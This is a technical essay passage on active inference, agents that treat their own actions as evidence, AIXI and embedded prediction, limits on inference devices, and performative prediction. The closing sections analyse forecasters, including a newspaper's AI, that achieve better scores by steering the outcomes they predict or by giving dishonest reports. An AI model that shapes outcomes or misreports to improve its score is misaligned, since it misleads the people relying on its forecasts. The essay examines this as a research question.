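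Suppose an agent's model puts the room at 20 degrees with variance 1, and a thermometer whose error also has variance 1 reads 16. If a single best guess m stands for the agent's belief, the formula of Buckley and colleagues becomes, with constants dropped,

F = ½(16 − m)² + ½(m − 20)²

Believing the thermometer (m = 16) gives a free energy of 8, and so does ignoring it (m = 20). The minimum is at m = 18, where F = 4. Belief revision can't go any lower, because the remaining 4 is the surprise of the reading. The model predicts readings around 20 with variance 1 + 1 = 2, and 4²/(2 × 2) = 4. Heating the room removes the rest:

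| Thermometer reading | Best guess | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 | 4 |
| 18 | 19 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

The agent needs to know whether its heater raises or lowers the reading, and Buckley and colleagues build this knowledge into it. An agent that minimizes free energy therefore still needs a world model, or at least needs to know the direction of its actions' effects.

Buckley and colleagues also simulated an agent that could move along a temperature gradient. It started at a temperature of 20, and the preferred temperature in its model was 4. While it couldn't move, its temperature estimate settled between the two. Once it could, it moved until it sensed 4. Throughout, its model falsely described a world whose forces would carry the agent to its preferred temperature anyway.

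### One number for forecast and wish

The 20 in the example does two jobs. It is the agent's forecast of the temperature, and it is the temperature the agent wants. The variance attached to it does two jsobs as well, which causes trouble. A smaller variance makes the agent act more forcefully, but it also gives the thermometer less influence on the estimate. With the thermometer at 16:

| Variance of the expectation | Best guess | Free energy saved per degree of heating, at first |
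|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.4 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 19.6 | 3.6 |

The agent with the strongest wish for warmth hardly notices that the room is cold. At a reading of −1, even the agent with variance 1 estimates the room at 9.5 degrees, so it would miss the danger to the pipes. A very accurate thermometer avoids the problem. If its error variance were 0.01 and the expectation's variance 1, the best guess would be 16.04 degrees and the incentive to heat 3.96. The objection therefore applies mainly to agents with poor sensors, which are the ones that most need good inference.

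The standard reply is to represent beliefs and preferences separately. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with beliefs about hidden states and preferences about observations. Such an agent can believe that the room is at 16 degrees and prefer a reading of 20. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) uses a similar arrangement with two models, an unbiased one for prediction and a temporary copy of it that is biased toward what the agent wants.

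This answers the objection, but the result looks much more like ordinary control, with a state estimate and a separate cost function. It also weakens the claim that one quantity serves for both perception and action, because the usual version of the theory then scores plans with a different formula from the one it uses for perception.

### Expected free energy

A plan's observations haven't happened yet, so the agent averages over the ones it predicts. The *expected free energy* G of a plan has two equivalent forms, and *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that they are equal:

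G = risk + ambiguity

G = −(average log preference) − (expected information gain)

*Risk* is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. *Ambiguity* is the average entropy of the observations when the state is known. *Information gain* is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about the state, measured as the divergence of the new beliefs from the old. The agent favours plans with low G, so it seeks preferred observations and informative ones.

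Wilson and colleagues use a small maze. Cheese is at the end of the left or right arm with equal odds, and an electric shock is at the end of the other. The agent can enter an arm, where it has to stay, or first visit a cue, an arrow that points to the cheese. It plans only one move ahead. Suppose its preferences give the cheese a probability of 0.6, the shock 0.1 and each of the two possible arrows 0.15. In bits:

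| First move | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either arm | 1.03 | 1 | 2.03 |
| Cue | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |

The agent visits the cue even though, on average, it prefers what it would find in an arm. Under the second formula, the cue's average log preference contributes 2.74, and one bit of information gain lowers that to 1.74.

This result depends on how the modeller defines the states. Wilson and colleagues assign both arms to a single hidden state because nothing the agent does there makes any difference. Entering an arm therefore yields no information. If the hidden state were the location of the cheese, entering an arm would reveal it as surely as the cue does. The arm's score would fall to 1.03, and the agent would enter an arm without visiting the cue first. An ordinary planner that looked two moves ahead would visit the cue under either definition, because it would then be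 sure of getting the cheese.

Expected free energy also rewards useless information. If a fair coin lies under a cup, lifting it gains one bit, even if no later decision depends on the coin. In dual control, a probe is worth making only if it improves later actions. As a partial remedy, Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only information about observations that the agent has preferences over.

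### The dark room

The *dark-room objection* is that if organisms minimize surprise, they might be expected to find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unpredictable happens in it.

Suppose a lit room shows one of four equally likely scenes and a dark room always shows darkness. If an agent's model is just an accurate forecast of each room, its average surprise is 2 bits in the lit room and 0 in the dark room. Buckley and colleagues instead measure surprise against what is typical of the organism's own habitat. If an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.04 and each scene 0.24, its surprise is 4.6 bits in the dark room and 2.1 bits in the lit room, so it leaves the dark room.

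The answer works only because the numbers 0.04 and 0.24 are fixed in advance. If the animal could learn them freely from experience, a long stay in the dark would make darkness normal. Buckley and colleagues suggest that evolution fixes them. The free energy principle doesn't by itself explain why animals want light or food.

Curiosity is a second possible answer to the dark-room problem. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) points out that without preferences, expected free energy reduces to information gain, and a dark room provides none. However, this requires the agent to be indifferent between observations. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) analyses a version in which the agent's own predictions take the place of its preferences. G is then the entropy of the predicted observations minus the information gain, and this difference equals the ambiguity.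 Ambiguity can't be less than 0, and it is exactly 0 in the dark room, so no other room can have a lower G.

### Whether curiosity follows from the principle

Millidge and colleagues show that the expected free energy rewards information because its definition includes that reward. Their most direct extension of variational free energy to future observations, the *free energy of the future*, lacks the reward, and subtracting the information gain from it gives the expected free energy. Proponents have presented the reward as a natural consequence of minimizing free energy into the future.

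They say that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration. But with exact inference and the same preferences, the penalty for information cancels with another term, leaving only the negative average log preference, so the agent is indifferent to information.

As a replacement they propose the *free energy of the expected future*, the divergence between what the unbiased model predicts and what the biased model describes. It has a clearer justification and keeps an information term, but it can lead to different choices. In the maze, with the states as Wilson and colleagues define them, the three quantities are:

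| Quantity to minimize | Either arm | Cue | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 2.03 | 1.74 | cue |
| Free energy of the future | 2.03 | 2.74 | arm |
| Free energy of the expected future | 1.03 | 1.74 | arm |

The last row is the risk on its own. It leaves out ambiguity, so it doesn't count the arm's unpredictable outcome against it.

### Comparison with planning as inference

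Control as inference also turns goals into probabilities, but it encodes them in an added optimality variable and leaves the model of the world unbiased. Active inference builds them into the probabilities of the observations. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) identify this as the main difference between the two. They also find that the difference disappears if the preferences alter P(observation | state) instead of the overall probability of each observation. Active inference then has exactly the same objective as control as inference with a fully observed state. In this case, P(observation | state) encodes the agent's goals, so observations can no longer provide evidence about the state.

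When the state is hidden, the two frameworks treat information differently. If the reward is the log preference and plans are fixed, control as inference adds the ambiguity to the expected cost, while active inference subtracts the information gain. The two scores differ by the entropy of the predicted observations. In the maze this entropy is one bit for every first move, so both frameworks favour the cue by 0.29 bits. However, lifting the cup to see the coin lowers the expected free energy by one bit but leaves the control-as-inference score unchanged, because the coin's appearance is never ambiguous. Millidge, Seth and colleagues conclude that control as inference explores only by acting at random.

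In *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020) find the frameworks closer than this. They place past readings and future targets in one sequence. For the cold room, it would be a reading of 16 now and a target of 20 from the next hour on. The variance is the thermometer's error for past entries and comes from the weight on discomfort for future ones. Active inference is then control as inference with a hidden state and a cost defined on observations. In a linear example, their program estimated the state for 50 steps, then switched to control and recovered the linear-quadratic regulator's solution. They regard the optimality variable as merely a way of allowing other cost functions.

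The two papers are compatible, because Imohiosen and colleagues fit the future targets as if they were data and give no reward for information. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) similarly says that control as inference is effectively active inference with the free energy of the future as its objective. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes active inference as a form of control as inference. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) links active inference to an older method, showing that in one limit an active inference controller is a PI controller, like the running-sum rule that cancelled the constant sunshine.

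### Agency in AI systems, and distinctive predictions

Wilson and colleagues propose active inference as a way to measure agency in AI systems. Their measure is *empowerment*, the largest mutual information between the action and the next observation that any way of choosing actions could produce. At the start of the maze, the two arms offer the same odds of cheese and shock, so the three actions have only two distinct effects and empowerment is 1 bit. Inside an arm, empowerment is 0. After the cue, all three actions have different, predictable results, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. They call these intermediate, low and high agency, and conclude that AI governance should shift from external constraints toward shaping AI systems' preferences as their empowerment grows.

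The evidence for this is thin. The maze is the only test, the experimenters set the agent's beliefs by hand, and the paper measures no existing AI system. The same agent receives all three grades depending on where it stands, so the measure describes the agent's situation at least as much as the agent itself. The measure also depends on how finely the modeller divides the observations. In a standard software version of the maze with 24 distinct observations, empowerment is at its maximum from the start, so Wilson and colleagues built a smaller one.

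The free energy principle on its own seems to make no predictions that other formalisms don't. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) defend it as a general method for modelling physical things, and say that it formalizes the truism that systems do on average what they do on average. In their account, anything coupled to its surroundings models them in a very trivial sense, much as the doorstop does in Virgo and colleagues' theorem. Because the principle fits everything that persists, no particular thing's behaviour can refute it.

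Specific models can be shown to be wrong if the modeller fixes the beliefs and preferences beforehand. Otherwise there is always a way to explain a failure. Wilson and colleagues attribute any unexpected behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a wrong model, never to the decision rule. With everything fixed, expected free energy predicts that an agent will give up something it prefers in order to see a coin that doesn't matter, which a pure cost minimizer would never do. But Millidge and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers have regularly added the same reward for information to other objectives. If people gave something up to see the coin, that would be evidence for such a reward, but it wouldn't show which theory the reward came from.

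## Agents whose model includes their own actions

A heating controller that minimizes free energy predicts its thermometer's readings but not its own actions. Some models predict both. A *sequence model*, such as a language model, learns from long records to predict each item from the ones before it. If the records alternate between what somebody did and what they then saw, the model learns to predict actions as well as observations. An engineer can turn it into an agent by carrying out the actions it predicts.

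### Taking one's own choice as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use an example with two boxes to show how such an agent can fool itself. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's records learns that whenever somebody opens the left box, the prize is in it, which is true when the expert opens it.

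The model then has to open a box without knowing where the prize is. It gives "left" and "right" a probability of 1/2 each, and picks "left" at random. Once "left" is in the record, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize on left | left) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The model is now certain of the prize, and it would have been just as certain if it had picked "right". The mistake is in the factor of 1, the probability that an expert opens the left box when the prize is there. No expert made this choice. If the model treats its action as an intervention, the factor drops out and

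P(prize on left | do(left)) = ½

Whatever the agent then finds in the box is ordinary evidence. It can learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

The delusion lowers the agent's payoff if the agent could have found out more before choosing. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the frog is worth −1, and looking inside both boxes reduces the payoff by 0.2. An agent that looks first gets 0.8, while one that guesses gets 0 on average. The deluded agent expects to get 1 by guessing, so it never looks.

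Experience doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Its probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. If it counts its own pull as evidence, the probability rises to 33%, because the pull multiplies arm 3's odds against any other arm by 6 and the loss only divides them by 3.

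In two of three simulated runs, the agent that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong arm. In one of those two, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In all three runs where the agent treated its actions as interventions, it ended up pulling mostly the best arm. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains their results. The corrected rule amounts to drawing one hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and doing what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true, which is called *Thompson sampling*.

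The remedy requires knowing what causes what. If somebody hides the prize in the chosen box after the agent has chosen, then choosing "left" causes the prize to be on the left, and intervening also gives a probability of 1. Records of choices and prizes look the same in both cases.

The delusion also disappears if the agent observes everything the expert knew. If the model can see the prize, it can't learn anything more about the prize from its own choice. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in the many tasks that come close to this, but they expect problems where the observations are ambiguous. Their paper opens with an invented conversation in which a fast-food assistant announces cheeseburgers, is told that the menu has tacos, agrees, and announces cheeseburgers again. On their account, the assistant has treated its own sentence as evidence about the menu.

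Ortega and colleagues propose to prevent this during training. The agent acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what she would have done at that point. Training adjusts the agent's prediction toward her choice, but the recorded history keeps the action the agent took. This works only if the expert is available during training. Old recordings don't show what she would have done after an action she didn't take, and Ortega and colleagues left open how to train from recordings alone.

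### Asking for a high return

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analysed a related failure in agents that learn from recordings. Its main example is the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns to predict actions from the current state and the total reward, or *return*, that followed. To use it, somebody enters a high return and carries out the predicted action. That action can be a gamble that paid off in the recordings only by luck. This is the same mistake the planner made, but here it comes from learning from data, as the model has no transition probabilities to misuse.

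In their example, a safe action always pays 1, and one of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the recordings contain both actions equally often, a third of the runs that earned 1 came from the gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the model has already learned the correct conditional probability.

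Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way reliably achieves a goal if and only if learning that a recorded run reached the goal wouldn't change the probabilities of the chance events in that run, given its actions. An *average* return of 1 meets this condition, but a return of 1 doesn't, because it reveals that the gamble paid off.

Their method, ESPER, therefore sorts the recordings into groups and replaces each run's return with the average of its group. One network assigns the groups and another tries to predict the next state from them. The first learns to make its groups useless for that prediction while still revealing which actions the agent took. In the example, each action would get its own group, and a request for 1 would always lead to the safe action. The best average scores, where 1 is the maximum, were:

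| Task | Conditioned on return | ESPER | CQL, which estimates the value of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The usual benchmarks had hidden the problem because hardly anything in them is random, so an action sequence that worked once will work again.

Ortega and colleagues had already given a general reason to expect such failures. Choosing a goal is an action, so it provides no evidence about hidden facts, yet the model conditions on the goal as if somebody had observed it. ESPER fixes this for chance events that vary within the recordings. It would not help with the two boxes, because an expert's recordings contain no frogs and both boxes have an average return of 1.

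### AIXI and the missing agent

A different design avoids self-delusion by never assigning probabilities to the agent's actions. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter used it in 2000 for AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run exactly.

At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives a *percept*, which is an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a certain broad class of programs can describe. Each environment gives a probability for the next percept, given the history and the latest action. Simpler environments start with more weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe gets about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20. After each percept, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave the percept. It then plans for the highest expected total reward.

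These hypotheses take actions as inputs and don't predict them, so if AIXI opens the left box at random, that choice doesn't change any hypothesis's weight. But the hypotheses also don't describe where the actions come from. AIXI could learn that a short circuit leads to poor rewards, but in every environment it considers, it goes on choosing freely afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a dualist for this reason, like the video game player in Demski and Garrabrant's survey.

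Computability causes a second gap. A program can approximate the probabilities in AIXI's hypotheses from below, with estimates that only rise, although there may be no way to compute how close they are. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than these probabilities. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore missing from the first one's hypotheses, and the usual guarantee that its predictions become accurate doesn't cover it.

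### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to include the agent in its own model is to predict actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI*. It uses *Solomonoff's universal distribution*, which gives more weight to simpler explanations of the whole sequence. From this distribution, it computes the probability of the next percept given everything so far, including the latest action. Explanations now also gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well. Researchers generally assumed that this design fails, but according to Wyeth and Hutter, nobody seems to have analysed it in detail.

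They tested it on perhaps the simplest environment, in which every action is 0 or 1 and the percept repeats the action. AIXI's predictor learns this whatever the agent does, but the joint predictor can fail to. For some infinite series of actions, the probability it gives to the percepts that occur shrinks toward zero. Wyeth and Hutter find this surprising, because a person would spot the pattern at once. No program could generate such a series, so it has to come from something like an adversary with unlimited computing power.

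The second surprise is that rescaling the predictor's probabilities fixes much of this problem. The universal distribution's probabilities for the next item can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs behind it stop producing output. If the agent rescales them at every step so that they add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic environment, again for every series of actions. So in these environments, the original predictor keeps reserving probability for the possibility that no further percept will arrive, rather than coming to expect the wrong one. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling is enough for environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

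These proofs cover the worst possible actions, whereas joint AIXI picks its own and might never pick harmful ones. The negative result therefore doesn't show that joint AIXI behaves badly, and the positive one shows only that its predictions become accurate. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that first extracts an environment from each explanation and then updates on percepts alone. Its predictions are never worse than AIXI's or joint AIXI's by more than a fixed factor, and Wyeth and Hutter suggest it may be the more natural definition.

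### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, start from the same idea but require the agent's hypotheses to include the agent itself. Each hypothesis, which they call a *universe*, gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and may contain other agents that predict this one. The agent holds a weighted mixture of universes and updates the weights after every action and every percept.

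The mixture gives a probability for the agent's next action, which is its self-model, and a probability for the next percept given that action. An agent with unlimited time ignores the self-model and searches for the policy with the highest expected reward under the percept predictions. A simpler agent optimizes only its next action and assumes that it will then act as its self-model predicts. Because its past actions were improved in this way, the self-model comes to predict further improvements. Both agents must give every action a positive probability, because conditioning on an action with probability zero is undefined.

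The central theorem is that if the mixture has a *grain of truth*, then with probability 1 the agent's predictions about its own future actions and percepts become indistinguishable from the true probabilities. A mixture has a grain of truth if it gives every history at least a fixed positive fraction of its true probability. This holds if the true universe, with the agent in it, has positive weight in the mixture.

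This doesn't contradict the slot machine example, because the deluded model there has no grain of truth. In all five of its hypotheses, whoever pulls the arms knows which one is best, so none of them describes the actual run, in which nobody knows. A wider set of hypotheses would include one in which an ignorant agent pulls arm 3 and usually loses, and the losses would raise that hypothesis's weight.

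A grain of truth is hard to guarantee, however. Suppose two agents play a game repeatedly, and each needs to include the other's policy among its hypotheses. The first agent's best policy depends on its hypotheses. If the second agent adds that policy to its own hypotheses, its beliefs and best policy change. The first agent then has to add the second's new policy, and each addition can require another. An agent's prior also partly determines what it will do, so changing the prior changes the universe that the prior has to include.

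One solution is the *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the same device. A program could ask whether it will output 1 more often than not, then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach because a program can approximate such an oracle with answers that eventually settle. Meulemans and colleagues adapt it to whole universes. As an alternative, they also prove that there is a universal predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. These are existence proofs for idealized agents, so they don't show that any practical system has a grain of truth.

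### Evidence about similar agents

In a mixture of universes, an agent's own action can be evidence about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues write that agents might resemble each other because they have a common origin, like two copies of one AI model or two animals that share genes, or because they separately arrived at the same solution to a problem.

The measure of resemblance is the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment under the prior. If the prior makes an agent equally likely to be a cooperator facing another cooperator or a defector facing another defector, policy and environment share 1 bit. If they share no information, the agent behaves exactly like one that keeps separate beliefs about itself and the world. A prior that favours simple universes always produces some shared information, because describing one program that occurs twice takes fewer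 bits than describing two different programs.

This ought to improve predictions, but the proven advantage is modest. Joint beliefs predict at least as well as separate ones on average, when universes are weighted by the agent's own prior. That guarantee would not help an agent whose prior overstates how alike agents are. Meulemans and colleagues also describe cases where the measured resemblance is large but joint and separate beliefs give identical predictions.

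### Whether such evidence should guide action

The disagreement is clearest in the *Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*. An agent plays one round against what may be a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent considers itself equally likely to do either, and believes that an opponent who isn't a copy would toss a coin. *Evidential decision theory* conditions on the agent's action, while *causal decision theory* intervenes on it:

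| Probability that the opponent is a copy | Cooperate, conditioning | Defect, conditioning | Cooperate, intervening | Defect, intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An evidential agent cooperates if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy. A causal agent always defects, because its choice doesn't affect what the other player does and defecting earns 1 more either way. Defenders of the evidential view reply that two copies can't act differently, so the outcomes worth 3 and 0 never occur, and the agent gets 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting.

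Meulemans and colleagues favor conditioning because it gives agents a way to cooperate that intervening rules out, and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The first reason is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks defecting is rational here, and the second is about what is easy to build. Meulemans and colleagues also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who has constructed cases in which causal decision theory leads an agent to choose inconsistently over time.

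Ortega and colleagues argue that an agent should treat its own actions as interventions, and they are clearly right about their two-box example. The correlation between choice and prize came from the expert's knowledge, so it vanishes when an agent without that knowledge chooses. When an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the correlation between their choices remains, because the same program produces both. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still defect. She would agree that an agent that has just defected should expect its copy to have defected too, but she denies that this expectation is a reason to cooperate.

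The convergence theorem can't settle the matter, because it guarantees accurate predictions about what the agent does, and choosing between two actions also depends on what would follow the one not taken. An agent that always defects learns that its twin defects, but it never cooperates and so never sees what its twin would do in that case. Meulemans and colleagues therefore prove that their agents come close to a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs. Agreement between the agents about what would have followed other choices requires further conditions.

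### Limits on devices inside the universe

A grain of truth lets agents predict each other well in the long run. The physicist David Wolpert asked whether their predictions could ever be guaranteed to be right. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) considers the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, whatever those laws are. An *inference device* is part of each history and has a setup and a conclusion. The setup is how somebody has configured the device, including the question it is to answer, and the conclusion is its answer, yes or no.

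A device *infers* a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" For example, a box with a lamp infers whether a room is warm or cold if one setting makes the lamp light exactly when the room is warm, and another makes it light exactly when the room is cold. The definition covers observation, prediction and memory because it doesn't depend on when the device answers.

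No device can infer everything. The box can't correctly answer "Is this lamp off?", because a lit lamp means yes and an unlit one means no. Wolpert shows that the same question can be restated as one about the future. In a deterministic universe, each present state in which the lamp is lit leads to a particular state tomorrow, so the question becomes whether tomorrow's state will lie outside the set of those states. The device can't be sure of answering correctly, even with unlimited computing power and the right answer already in its program. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, in this limited sense, to think that enough knowledge of the present would make unerring prediction possible.

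His main theorem is that two devices can't infer each other if they are *distinguishable*, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. To see why, suppose two boxes could each infer whether the other's lamp is lit. To answer "Is it lit?", the first box must have a setting that makes its lamp match the second's. To answer "Is it off?", the second must have a setting that makes its lamp the opposite of the first's. Because the boxes are distinguishable, both settings can occur at once, but then the lamps would have to both match and differ, which is impossible.

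### Control as a kind of inference

Wolpert treats control as inference with an extra requirement. A device *semi-controls* a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup of the device forces the quantity to take that value. It *controls* the quantity if its conclusion is also correct about the resulting value. In his view, someone who forces a quantity to a value without knowing the value doesn't fully control it. Control therefore implies inference, so the impossibility results for inference also apply to control. No device can control itself, and no two distinguishable devices can control each other.

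The theorem depends heavily on the reporting requirement. Suppose each of two people has a switch that operates the other's lamp. Each can force the other's lamp on or off, so each semi-controls the other's. But neither can also make their own lamp report the result, because the other person's switch operates it. The theorem thus allows mutual influence, but not mutual influence with guaranteed knowledge. It also doesn't support the claim that a competent controller needs a model, because Wolpert's definition of control excludes a thermostat that keeps a room within bounds without reporting anything.

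### What the limits leave possible

The proofs are about guaranteed correct answers, and the limits are less strict when answers only have to be right with some probability. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 is always right and 0 is no better than guessing. If two devices each have two equally likely setups, chosen independently, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4. Both could reach 1/2, for example, if each device were always right about one of its two questions and guessed at the other. Meulemans and colleagues' agents don't violate the theorem, because they converge on correct probabilities, which is weaker than guaranteeing a correct yes or no for every setup.

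The theorem also depends on requiring each device to answer both forms of a yes-or-no question, such as "Is it on?" and "Is it off?" Two lamps that are always in the same state are perfectly correlated, but neither infers the other, because neither can answer yes to "Is it off?" by lighting up when the other is off. Wolpert considers this requirement innocuous, since anyone who has really observed something could answer either form, but he acknowledges that many of his results depend on it.

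For any quantity that can take at least two values, some device infers it, and one device may be able to infer a quantity that another cannot. Devices whose setups constrain each other can infer each other. Three devices can also infer one another in a circle, where the first infers the second, the second infers the third, and the third infers the first, even when every pair is distinguishable. This is impossible only if all three can be set up independently at once.

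Wolpert also defines a stronger ability, in which one device can force another into any chosen setup and infer its conclusion there. No two devices can do this to each other, distinguishable or not, so a universe contains at most one device that can do it to all the others. He half-jokingly calls this result, together with the theorem about distinguishable devices, a "monotheism theorem". A follow-up, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), shows that the difficulty of inferring a quantity can depend heavily on the device. The complexity of inferring it can be arbitrarily high for one device and close to the minimum for another that has this stronger ability over the first.

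Wolpert points out that adaptive controllers already calculate how information they gain later will change their actions. He therefore rejects the stronger claim, made by some earlier writers, that a prediction can't take into account what happens when the person it concerns learns of it.

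## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can look for one that will still be accurate after they hear it. But another forecast may score better, because the forecaster's influence can also make the outcome easier to predict.

Suppose a newspaper prints the probability that the town's depot will run out of heating oil in the coming week. Readers who see a high number buy early. If the newspaper prints p, the depot runs out with probability

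f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

In a week without a forecast, the probability is 0.1. The newspaper only prints a number and does not buy or sell oil. Does it control the depot?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* when it helps bring about or prevent what it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, and the rate makes default more likely. The paper notes that the resulting probabilities are interventional, so f(p) is the probability of a shortage given do(print p). Performativity differs from the dual effect, in which an action changes what the controller learns.

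### Stable and optimal forecasts

A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would have a lower expected error on the outcomes that follow from announcing the original one. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, this means the forecast p is a *fixed point*, p = f(p), where f(p) is the probability of the event once p is announced. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected error when each forecast is scored on the outcomes that follow from announcing that forecast.

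The newspaper's expected squared error is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p):

| Printed | Probability of a shortage once printed | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

The only accurate forecast, 0.5, has the highest expected error. The optimal forecasts, 0 and 1, are each wrong by 0.1.

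Perdomo and colleagues study *retraining*, the usual response when a model's data seem to drift. Suppose the newspaper prints 0.9 for a year, finds that the depot ran out in 82% of weeks, and prints 0.82 the next year, then 0.756, 0.705 and so on. Each round moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so after ten rounds the newspaper prints about 0.54. For squared error, retraining always converges if a change in the forecast changes the outcome's probability by a smaller amount, which here means a slope below 1.

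They also prove that stable and optimal forecasts can't be far apart when influence is weak. At the depot's slope of 0.8, their upper bound on the distance is 1.6, which is no constraint on forecasts between 0 and 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a range of influence in which retraining converges to the worst-scoring model. For squared error, that range is slopes between 0.5 and 1, which includes the depot's.

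The retrained newspaper raises the probability of a shortage in the town from 0.1 to 0.5, although its forecasts follow the record and no step in its training compared one future with another. By contrast, a newspaper that searches for the lowest error chooses its announcement for its effect on the depot, which is control in the sense of the first section.

Like Conant and Ashby's regulator, this second newspaper makes the outcome predictable, whether or not that keeps the depot full. If the constant in f were 0.09 instead of 0.1, its best forecast would be 0, and the depot would run out in 9% of weeks. With a constant of 0.11, its best forecast would be 1, and the depot would run out in 91% of weeks.

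### Several accurate forecasts, or none

An event can have more than one accurate forecast if the forecast affects the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. With the reaction curve chosen in the paper, publishing a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would make the probability of a run match the forecast. Retraining moves any forecast that starts below 0.6 to 0.1, and any that starts above 0.6 to 0.9. The first forecast therefore determines whether the bank will probably survive, and the final forecast is accurate in both cases.

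Forecasts can also defeat themselves. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the prophet Jonah, who announced that Nineveh would be destroyed. Its inhabitants repented, and the city survived. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the event is certain if its forecast probability is below one half and impossible otherwise. No forecast can then be accurate, and repeated retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

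That failure happens only when people's reactions jump suddenly. If the probability changes continuously with the forecast, an accurate forecast always exists. Suppose readers of a shortage warning save oil, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. Retraining then moves the forecast back and forth across 0.5 until it settles there. In this town 0.5 is also the optimal forecast, because a newspaper that printed 0 or 1 would usually be wrong.

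### What scoring rules can secure

A *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, gives an honest report the best expected score as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. If the probability of a shortage were 0.7 whatever the newspaper printed, printing 0.7 would have an expected squared error of 0.21, and printing any other number would have a higher one.

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule could keep forecasters honest when their reports affect the outcome. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point. For any rule that makes honesty the unique best policy when reports have no effect, and for any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction curve with that fixed point and no other. The curve has a slope below 1, but some dishonest report still scores better than the honest one.

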